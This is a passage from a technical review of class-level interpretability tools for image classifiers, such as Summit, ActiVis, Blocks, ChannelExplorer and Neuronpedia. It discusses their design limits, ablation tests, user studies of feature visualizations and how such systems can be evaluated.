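Hohman and colleagues compared black bears with brown bears by taking the intersection of their attribution graphs, which consists of the channels and connections that appear in both. The channels outside the intersection, such as those for black or brown fur, seem to distinguish the bears. However, Summit's interface displays only one graph at a time, and Hohman and colleagues leave comparison within the tool to future work.

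An intersection also depends on where Summit cuts off each graph. Suppose the cutoff for both bear classes is a PageRank score of 0.010, and a snout channel scores 0.011 for black bears and 0.009 for brown bears. The channel appears in only the black bear graph and looks like a distinguishing feature, although it is about equally important for both classes. Showing both scores would prevent this misunderstanding.

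Even a single graph can be too large to read, so Summit has a slider that removes the channels with the lowest activation counts and moves the rest towards the centre. However, Summit selected the channels by PageRank, which can rank them differently. In the earlier example with three channels, the hand channel had a higher PageRank than the water channel but a lower count. The slider would therefore remove the hand channel before the water channel, and a user simplifying a tench graph could lose its most interesting feature.

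### Returning to the photographs

A user who notices something odd in a summary needs to see the photographs it summarizes. The ten patches that Summit displays for a channel come from the whole dataset, so Hohman and colleagues had to look up the tench photographs separately.

Showing the photographs from the selected class that activate each channel most strongly would save users that step and need little storage. For every channel in every class, the tool would store the ID numbers of the top ten photographs, which comes to about 55 million ID numbers, or 220 MB.

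### Photographs and groups in one table

A class is the smallest group a user can select in Summit. In ActiVis, a row of the table can describe a single example, a class, or any set of examples that meets a user-defined condition, such as questions containing the word "where".

Kahng and colleagues compute the rows for all groups with one matrix multiplication. The matrix *A* has a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. The matrix *S* has a row for each photograph and a column for each group, with a 1 if the photograph belongs to the group and a 0 if it doesn't. If *D* has the group sizes on its diagonal, the group averages are

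$$\bar{A} = D^{-1} S^{\mathsf{T}} A$$

The following example gives the activations of a hand channel and a water channel for three tench photographs and one lionfish photograph. The third tench and the lionfish are underwater.

| Row | Hand channel | Water channel |
|---|---|---|
| Tench 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Tench 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Tench 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Lionfish | 0 | 6 |
| Average of the tench group | 5 | 3 |
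| Average of the underwater group | 0 | 7 |

The third tench belongs to both groups, but its row is much more like the underwater average than the tench average. A user can see this immediately when the three rows are next to each other. The tench average alone would not show that one of the photographs is so different.

The time this calculation takes is proportional to the number of examples. Kahng and colleagues found that it takes about as long as testing the model. They tried ActiVis on several datasets, including one with five million training examples. Creating a new group takes longer than displaying an existing one, because the program first has to load the dataset and check which examples meet the condition.

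Kahng and colleagues suggest that developers run an object detector on photographs and use its output to define groups, such as all photographs that contain a dog. For the tench class, an interesting group would be the photographs without hands. If the detector misses some hands, this group will wrongly include photographs that show them.

They settled on the table after two earlier designs. The first showed the activations in every layer, but for only one example at a time, so users could not compare examples. The second allowed comparisons but gave every operation in the model its own block, which became overwhelming because a complex model can have close to a hundred operations. In the final version, users choose a part of the model from a diagram and see the activations for that part only.

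One researcher wanted more detail than averages, so Kahng and colleagues considered adding each neuron's variance and distribution. Others warned that these could also be misleading, because they describe one neuron at a time and can miss patterns across many neurons. The team instead added a map next to the table, with one dot per example. Hovering over a group's row highlights its members on the map, so users can see whether they form one cluster or several.

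### Ordering classes by confusion

A table with 1,000 class rows also needs a sensible order. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo et al., 2017) presents Blocks, a tool that orders classes so that those the network tends to confuse are adjacent, and demonstrates it mainly on InceptionV1.

The tool's main view is a confusion matrix, a grid in which each cell counts how many photographs of one class the network labelled as another. The order of the classes determines whether the grid shows a pattern. Suppose a network confuses tabby cats with tiger cats, and buses with trucks. The mistakes are scattered across the grid if the order is tabby cat, bus, tiger cat, truck, but they form two blocks along the diagonal if both cats are listed before both vehicles.

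For ImageNet, Blocks can take the class order from WordNet's hierarchy. For datasets without a hierarchy, it offers algorithms that search for an order with clear blocks. Alsallakh and colleagues found that over 98% of misclassifications in the networks they examined fell into two large blocks, one for natural objects and one for artificial ones. Smaller blocks inside these contained most of the confusions.

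A confusion matrix for 1,000 classes has a million cells, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 photographs, so at least 95% of the cells are empty. A screen has room for one pixel per cell, and users could easily miss a single coloured pixel. Blocks therefore surrounds each non-empty cell with a faint halo, which enlarges it to 3 × 3 pixels. It also leaves out the diagonal, because the correct labels there would dominate the colours.

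Users can also hide cells with low counts. With 50 validation photographs per class, a threshold of 10 leaves only the pairs where at least a fifth of one class received the same wrong label. Alsallakh and colleagues found that such repeated confusions between classes far apart in the order often indicate problems with the data.

The confusion matrix shows mistakes but not which neurons contribute to them. Blocks therefore also has a response map, which lists the classes in the same order and shows each neuron's average response to each class. Unlike Summit, it keeps some information about position by shrinking each activation map to, for example, 4 × 4 values and giving each value its own column of pixels. With 16 values per channel, mixed4c's 512 channels take up 8,192 pixels, more than four times the width of a 1,920-pixel screen. With one value per channel, they would take up just over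 a quarter of the screen's width.

When a user selects a group *G* of classes, Blocks sorts the neurons by how well they separate it from the rest:

$$R_G(N) = \frac{Q_{1/4}\big(\{f_N(x) : x \in G\}\big)}{Q_{3/4}\big(\{f_N(x) : x \notin G\}\big)}$$

Here, $f_N(x)$ is neuron *N*'s response to photograph *x*, summed over the activation map. The numerator is the value that three-quarters of the group's photographs reach or exceed, and the denominator is the value that three-quarters of the other photographs do not exceed. A score above 1 means the neuron responds more strongly to most of the group than to most other photographs. Computing the score requires each photograph's response, so class averages are not enough. Storing both the sum and the maximum for every photograph and channel would take 56 GB.

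No neuron in the first of the network's nine modules responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but some in the sixth did. A few neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because they detected a pose that vehicles and mammals share. The class order makes this easy to see because each group forms its own bright band, whereas an alphabetical list would spread the same responses over hundreds of rows.

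Users can also start from a neuron and colour the class hierarchy by its average response. This shows which classes the neuron responds to, which a gallery of neurons does not. Summit's counts could support the same feature, since each column of the matrix has a number for each of the 1,000 classes. Someone who clicked on a finger channel and sorted the classes by its count would probably find tench near the top, even if they hadn't suspected a link to fish.

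Clicking on a neuron in Blocks also displays photographs that strongly activate it. Alsallakh and colleagues used these to interpret the four neurons in the sixth module that were most relevant to strawberries. The first detects red objects, the next two detect dots and bumps, and the last detects triangular natural objects. They found that photographs of unripe strawberries and greyscale photographs of strawberries did not activate the first neuron, and that the network often misclassified them. This finding is more useful than a list of features because a developer can learn from it which photographs to add to the training data.

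Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues argue that Blocks does not suit many large modern networks, because it relies on the assumption that early layers already perform classification. This is a fair criticism of one use of the tool, in which Alsallakh and colleagues retrained an older network with extra branches that made its early layers sort photographs into broad groups. But the order of the classes comes from WordNet or from the network's mistakes, so it does not depend on that assumption. Although Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also describe Blocks as limited to broader groups of classes, it has a separate window that sorts the photographs of a class into subgroups by how similar their activations are. One subgroup of the mushroom class consists of red mushrooms.

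### Where the displays fill up

Blocks and Summit show one mark per class, so their displays do not grow with the number of photographs in the dataset. ChannelExplorer's views show every photograph separately. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues report that ChannelExplorer's computation grows linearly with the number of photographs, but that its views become less effective beyond about 100 photographs per class, because the dots in the scatterplot crowd together and the other two views have too many columns to compare.

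Screen width is part of the problem. A heatmap of ten classes with 100 photographs each has 1,000 columns, so each column gets fewer than two pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. Ten full ImageNet classes would need up to 13,000 columns, which would fill almost seven screens at one pixel per column. A larger monitor would help only a little, because readers would still have to compare thousands of thin stripes.

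The similarity view grows even faster because it compares every photograph with every other one. Its matrix has 490,000 cells for the 700 photographs that Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded, and 169 million for 13,000. They describe the tool's computation as linear, which may be a good approximation for a few hundred photographs, but drawing this matrix cannot scale linearly with the number of photographs.

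An interface can load a sample instead of the whole dataset, but the sample may miss a small subgroup. ActiVis displays about 1,000 examples by default and lets users add their own test cases, while the averages in its table can still cover the whole dataset. ChannelExplorer could combine the columns for a large class into a few, such as one for each cluster of photographs, and let users open a cluster to see its members.

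ChannelExplorer uses the whole dataset to find the highest and lowest values in each layer, because a small selection of the data can give misleading ones. The colours depend on these values. If each class had its own colour scale, the strongest response in one class would look the same as the strongest in another, even if one were 5 and the other 50.

### Browsers for language-model features

Some of the largest current browsers cover language models. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, hosts over five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, and its search covers 50 million features and similar units. If both figures refer to the same features, the platform has about 100 kilobytes per feature, enough for a good selection of examples but not every response. Its list of models includes no image classifier.

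Users can search feature descriptions by meaning, or enter text to see which features respond to it most. Each feature's page shows the examples that activate it most strongly, the outputs it promotes and how often it is active. Users can also test the feature on their own text. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the strongest examples can be misleading, a problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues also found in BERT.

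Google's PAIR research group made a map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The group used UMAP to place the features and a language model to name the clusters. Many of the features concern programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code. Like NeuroCartography's map, this one shows how features relate to each other, whereas Summit's map shows how classes relate.

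Summarizing a group of inputs is harder with these browsers. A language model has no fixed list of classes, so users have to put together their own groups, such as 1,300 sentences about fishing. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* describes requests that can hold up to four prompts for one large model, with at most 256 tokens (pieces of text) per prompt, so 1,300 sentences would take 325 requests. A short program could send them, but it would also have to count which features were active most often, as Summit does for photographs.

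Results that cannot be prepared in advance can still be saved for reuse. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site does this for searches that run text through a model, so that users can reload or share the results immediately. Recomputing them would take about ten seconds, or much longer when the GPUs are busy. A class-level tool could save results for user-defined groups in the same way, so that only the first person to open a group has to wait.

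An online browser also lasts only as long as someone maintains it. The company Goodfire released an interface for exploring the features of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, but retired it in February 2026, according to an update in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. People can run their own copies of Neuronpedia with their own models and data, so they depend less on the public website. Hohman and colleagues likewise published Summit's code and data, and anyone with a copy can open the interface without a GPU.

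### Design demands

These cases lead to the following demands on a class-level tool:

- Keep at least one value per channel and photograph. Class counts alone would force the program to run the network again to separate muskoxen from bulls.
- Mark each summary with the version of the network and dataset it describes, because a summary of last month's network looks just as convincing after retraining.
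- Show similarity values beside any map of the classes. A difference of ten photographs in a hundred was enough to move the horsecart from the machines to the animals.
- Let users start from a channel and list its classes, as Blocks does. Searching by name or sorting by accuracy would not lead anyone to the fingers in tench photographs.
- Give a channel's score for both classes in a comparison. Otherwise, a snout channel just below the cutoff for brown bears looks like a feature of black bears alone.
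- Filter channels by the measure that selected them, so that the slider doesn't remove the hand channel before the water channel.
- Allow single photographs in the same table as group averages, as ActiVis does, and save the groups that users define.
- Count every photograph but limit how many appear on the screen. ChannelExplorer's views become hard to read long before they contain a full ImageNet class.
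- Link every channel to photographs from the selected class, including those that the network got wrong. This is how a developer would discover that unripe strawberries are a problem.
- Publish the prepared data along with the interface, so that people can still use it if the website closes, as Goodfire's did.

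## Testing whether class summaries are true and useful

A tool could meet all of these demands and still mislead people about a class. To trust a summary of tench, we would want to know whether the hand channels also respond to new photographs of tench, whether the network recognizes fewer tench without those channels, and whether people who read the summary learn something correct about the network. Each question needs its own test, because a channel can respond to hands in every new photograph without affecting the label, and an accurate summary can be too confusing to use.

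### Checking a summary on other photographs

Summit's counts come from the ImageNet photographs that InceptionV1 was trained on, and a channel might respond more reliably to these than to new ones. The simplest check is to repeat the count on photographs outside the training set.

ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, but this is enough to check a large effect. Suppose Summit records a hand channel in 60% of training photographs of tench and 3% of those of other classes. If the 60% figure holds for new photographs, the channel should appear in about 30 of the 50, and any count from 23 to 37 would be consistent with that. If the channel were no more common in tench than in other classes, the count would be one or two. However, 50 photographs are too few to tell whether the true share is 60% or 65%.

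Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for the neurons that matter most to a class by ranking them on training photographs and then measuring their importance on validation photographs. They needed separate photographs because some of the highest scores in any ranking are partly due to luck, so the same neurons tend to look less important on new data.

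Resampling is another check, and it needs no new photographs. For a class of 1,300 photographs, the program draws 1,300 of them at random, allowing repeats, and computes the summary again. After 100 rounds, the program can count how often each channel appeared in the summary. A channel far above the cutoff would appear in nearly every round, and one right at the cutoff in about half. At 30 seconds per run of PageRank, 100 rounds take 50 minutes for one class. For all 1,000 classes, they would take about ten hours on the 80 processor cores of Summit's workstation.

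Neither check would reveal that the photographs are unrepresentative. If people also hold the fish in most of the validation photographs, the hand channels will pass. Learning how the network handles tench in general would require other photographs, such as ones of tench underwater. A check of Summit's connections should also count whole paths, because counting single edges again would not reveal the false paths that pooling can create.

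A summary also depends on its settings, such as Summit's 3% threshold. Hohman and colleagues remark that these settings mattered little as the number of images increased, but they give no figures, and in some cases more photographs would not help. If the strongest channel in a layer always holds 3.2% of the summed maxima and the next always holds 2.5%, Summit records only the strongest at a threshold of 3% but both at 4%. In a class of 1,300 photographs, the second channel's count is therefore 0 at the first threshold and 1,300 at the second, and the disagreement would be just as large with a million photographs. A better test would keep the photographs fixed, vary the threshold from, say, 1% to 10%, and report how much the resulting lists of channels overlap.

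### Switching neurons off

Ablation means switching a neuron off to measure what the network loses. The program sets only that neuron's activation map to zero, then runs the test photographs through the network again.

Bau and colleagues did this with VGG-16, which they used to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They switched off the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer one at a time and, for each class, ranked the neurons by how much accuracy fell. They measured how accurately the network distinguished that class from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four most important neurons for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of switching off several neurons together.

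| Neurons switched off | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Switching off the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while switching off the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

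This is good evidence that a short list of neurons can account for most of what a layer contributes to a class, an assumption behind any readable class summary. It doesn't show that Summit's lists contain the right neurons, because Bau and colleagues selected neurons by ablation, while Summit's lists are based on activation. One could test Summit by switching off its top 20 channels for a class and comparing the result with switching off 20 random channels from the same layer. If accuracy on the class fell by about the same amount in both cases, Summit's lists would contain channels that respond to the class but contribute little to its label.

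Computing time is not a serious obstacle. At the speed Brendel and Bethge measured for ResNet-50, one pass over ImageNet's validation set takes about 88 seconds. At that speed, switching off each of InceptionV1's 5,488 main channels in turn and recording the losses for all 1,000 classes would take about 134 hours on one GPU, or 17 on eight.

Researchers should report the loss in accuracy for each class, because an overall figure can hide a large loss in one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) points out that when every class has the same number of test photographs, the loss in overall accuracy is the average of the class losses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if removing a neuron lowered accuracy on one class by 80 percentage points without affecting the others, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points. The paper therefore also records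 the largest loss that removing each neuron causes in any class.

The largest of 1,000 accuracy losses will often be partly due to luck, since each validation photograph accounts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy. It would be safer to identify the worst-affected class using half of the photographs and measure its loss on the other half.

Averages can also show when neurons have other uses. In the table, overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points after Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 neurons for ski resorts. Ski resorts are only one of 365 classes and can account for at most 0.27 points of this loss, so the rest must have come from other kinds of scene.

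Ablation can miss important neurons. If two channels detect hands and the later layers need only one of them, switching off either one alone makes no difference, so both look unimportant. Switching off all the hand channels together would avoid this, and the groups that NeuroCartography finds would be useful for this.

Switching a neuron off can also make it look more important than it is. The frame detector in mixed3a is active in every photograph, so the later layers have never received input without its activity. If switching it off lowered accuracy, the cause might be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information about the frame. Replacing its activation map with the average map over many photographs would be a fairer test.

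Testing tench photographs with and without hands separately would help. In an invented example, the network recognizes 66 of 70 tench photographs with hands and 27 of 30 without. When the hand channels are switched off, it recognizes only 30 of the 70 with hands but still 27 of the 30 without. Accuracy falls only on photographs with hands, as we would expect if the channels detect hands and the network relies on them. If accuracy had fallen equally in both groups, the channels would more likely detect something else, such as the fish's skin.

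### Removing the lowest-ranked channels

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tested the bottom of ChannelExplorer's ranking for InceptionV3's mixed10 layer, which includes the channel that responds to the photograph's border. They removed channels from the bottom up and measured mean average precision on ImageNet's evaluation photographs. A class's average precision is high if the network scores photographs of that class above other photographs, and mean average precision is the average over all classes.

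Removing the lowest 74% of the channels did not affect the measure. The network also ran 12.1% faster on an ordinary processor, but on a GPU it ran no faster until 70% of the channels were removed.

The result shows that the network can keep its average performance without these channels, which supports leaving them out of a general summary. It is weaker evidence that the ranking works, because a network with many redundant channels might also perform as well after losing a random selection. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues compared their method with two established ways of shrinking a network, both of which removed 40% of the weights and left accuracy about the same. Their main text doesn't report a comparison with random removal, which would be the most direct test of the ranking.

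The average may also hide losses in a few classes, since a channel that ranks low for the selected classes may be useful for others. This effect can be large. When Bau and colleagues removed 492 of the network's neurons, it still recognized most ski resorts but hardly anything else.

### Asking people whether groups make sense

Ablation can show that a neuron matters, but not whether people understand what it does. Park and colleagues partly tested this understanding for NeuroCartography by asking online workers to judge its groups of neurons.

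Each question showed example patches for six neurons. In most questions, five neurons came from the same group and the sixth was an intruder chosen at random from the rest of the network. In the others, all six were chosen at random. The workers knew that some sets had no related neurons, but not how many intruders to expect. They selected the neurons that seemed to belong together and gave them a short label.

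The study had 99 sets: about 43 with groups from NeuroCartography, 43 with hand-picked groups, and 14 with only random neurons. In total, 244 workers made 3,374 judgements, or about 34 per set.

| Source of the set | Intruders wrongly accepted | Average similarity of workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 30.6% | |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.51 |
| Hand-picked groups | 6.1% | 0.59 |

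The figure for random sets is a baseline that shows how readily people see a pattern where there is none. NeuroCartography's groups did much better than the random sets, although workers accepted intruders almost twice as often as in the hand-picked groups. Park and colleagues also compared real members with intruders by how often workers included each one. Workers included the real member more often in about 91% of comparisons for NeuroCartography's groups, against 97% for hand-picked groups.

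The researchers compared the labels using a program that scores how similar two phrases are in meaning. Labels for different sets had an average similarity of 0.30, so workers who saw the same group tended to describe it in similar ways. Their agreement doesn't prove the descriptions were right, because everyone could agree on a label that fits only the neurons' strongest responses.

The intruders were also quite easy to spot. A random intruder among dog-face neurons might detect diagonal stripes or car wheels. A cat-face neuron from the same layer would be a much better test of whether the group has a precise meaning.

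Using a program instead of workers would make such tests cheaper, but the program's results need to be checked against people's judgments first. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which computed measures of explanation quality did not match human rankings. For SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues ran user studies to compare their computed measures of how clear, similar and polysemantic neurons are with people's impressions.

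### Predicting what a neuron responds to

A sensible-sounding label may still be useless for predicting what the neuron does. Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict what activates channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly, usually next to others that activated it very weakly. They then decided which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. The reference images were either optimized images or real photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

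| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50% |
| Full set of optimized images | 82% |
| Full set of photographs | 92% |
| One optimized image | 65% |
| One photograph | 73% |

The first three results come from an experiment with 10 participants and the last two from one with 23. Guessing would be right half the time, so someone who knew the answer in 64% of cases and guessed in the rest would score 82%. By the same reasoning, a score of 65% means knowing the answer in only 30% of cases.

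This suggests that Summit's graphs should show a few patches for each channel from the start. They represent each channel with a single optimized image, which was the least informative kind of reference in these experiments, and users have to hover over the channel to see photographs and more optimized images. Showing patches immediately would take up more space but should help people who skim the graph.

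Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, which eases the concern that published examples are unrepresentative.

However, Borowski and colleagues designed the task to show how well people do in good conditions. They chose the two new photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations, so a participant might only have to tell a dog from a bridge. A reader of a class summary often needs to judge moderate responses, for example to a tench photograph in which only a fingertip is visible. The reference photographs and the new ones also came from the same dataset, so the test would not reveal a channel that responds to something different in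 other datasets, as in the interpretability illusion.

Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave participants the harder task of predicting how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a neuron's activation. They were right 68% of the time with optimized images and 60% without any visualization. Simpler visualizations helped about as much as the optimized images, and experts and online workers gave similar results.

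The task is closer to what we need to know about tench, because it asks which part of the photograph causes the response. It also shows why the baseline matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement it makes to people's predictions:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without explanation})$$

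By this measure, the optimized images had a utility of only 0.08, because people could already answer many of the questions by looking at the photograph. Reporting only the 68% would make the images seem much more helpful than they were.

More accurate networks don't seem to solve the problem. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared networks that differed in size, training data, architecture and training method, and found that none of these differences made individual neurons easier for people to understand. The comparison assumes that features correspond to single neurons, so it leaves open whether combinations of neurons, such as sparse autoencoder features, would be easier to understand.

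*VITAL* (2025) presents a newer method meant to improve feature visualizations, and includes a user study in which participants predict the effect of covering parts of an image. Using an established test makes it easier to tell whether a new method is more informative or only produces more attractive pictures.

These studies all concern single neurons. A similar experiment for class summaries could show participants Summit's graph for tench and two new photographs of the fish, then ask which of the two the network labels correctly. A second group would answer the same question after studying ordinary tench photographs instead of the graph, for the same length of time. If both groups did equally well, the graph would have added nothing to what people can learn from photographs.

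### Evaluating whole tools

Hohman and colleagues tested no such predictions and did not run a user study. They demonstrated Summit through their own explorations of classes including tench, lionfish and bears. They also presented it to researchers in industry and at government laboratories, and discussed plans for long-term studies in which these researchers would try Summit on their own models.

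The explorations show that people who know the tool well can find something interesting with it, but not how many other users would find the hands in the tench graph, or how often someone would reach a convincing but false explanation.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues asked nine graduate students to use ChannelExplorer, each in a one-hour session led by one of the researchers. All nine had taken a course on deep learning, and four were working in the field. They looked at 25 photographs, five from each of five classes. A class-level tool would have to summarize the full classes, which could together contain up to 6,500 photographs, so the study can't show whether the displays would remain useful at that scale.

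The students agreed on some obvious patterns, such as the confusion between the two classes of sharks. They agreed less about which class had the most varied activations, with five choosing Persian cats and four choosing white sharks. Two students picked at random had a 44% chance of having given the same answer, compared with 20% if everyone had guessed among the five classes at random. When the students had to find the layers responsible for a confusion, their answers ranged from mixed6 to mixed10. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues conclude that the tool can narrow down where a problem lies but cannot pinpoint the layer or channel.

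In the last task, the students looked for channels that were misleading the network. They all chose channels from the bottom half of the heatmap, and removing these did not change the network's performance. But the researchers had already found that they could remove 74% of the channels without affecting performance, so removing random channels from the bottom half would probably not have changed it either.

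Small studies like this are common for visual analytics systems, which combine automatic analysis with interactive displays. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 30 papers on such systems from the 2021 IEEE Visualization Conference. Of these, 22 included observations of people using the system, with an average of 4.7 participants, and 12 described how an imaginary user might work with it. Only three included controlled experiments comparing the system with another, with an average of 18 participants.

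Wu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers about the reviews they had received and sorted 257 complaints into 36 types, seven of which concern evaluation. Reviewers complained that studies were incomplete, did not explain their methods, used unrealistic users or data, and lacked a comparison or numerical results. They also questioned whether the discoveries were new or correct, and whether researchers had reported only the experts' favourable comments.

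Wu and colleagues then asked 17 researchers to respond to the criticisms. The researchers' main defence was that controlled comparisons are difficult. Many fields have no fair alternative to compare a system with and no standard set of tasks, and many competing systems are unavailable because their developers have not released the code. Observing experts at work can also show how a complicated system fits into real projects, which a short laboratory task may miss.

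But they did not reject the criticisms. Some said describing an imaginary user does not count as evaluation, and ten considered evaluation a major challenge for the field. They suggested testing the parts of a system separately, comparing the finished version with early prototypes, recording what users do, and following them over longer periods. They disagreed about whether reviewers should demand controlled comparisons.

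The interviewees were all visualization researchers, some of whom Wu and colleagues knew personally, and they described the reviews from memory. Their answers give a good idea of how the field sees its own problems, but the intended users of these systems might have different complaints. The survey of papers is stronger evidence that controlled comparisons are rare.

The defence is reasonable for a system built around one hospital's records, but less convincing for tools that explain image classifiers. Summit's code and data, InceptionV1 and ImageNet are all public. An obvious baseline for a class summary is a folder of photographs from the class, each with a heatmap. The study need not have many participants either. If answers are independent, detecting an improvement from 60% to 68%, as in Zimmermann's experiment, would take about 560 answers per condition for an 80% chance of success.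 With 18 participants, that is about 31 questions each per condition.

Researchers can also create a test case with a known answer. They could train a classifier on photographs in which a small red tag appears in only one class and a small blue tag appears equally often in every class. Editing the tags out of test photographs would confirm which tag the network relies on. Half of the participants would use a class summary to look for the shortcut, and the other half would use photographs and single-image heatmaps. The researchers could count how many people in each group found the red tag, how long they took and how many wrongly chose the blue one.
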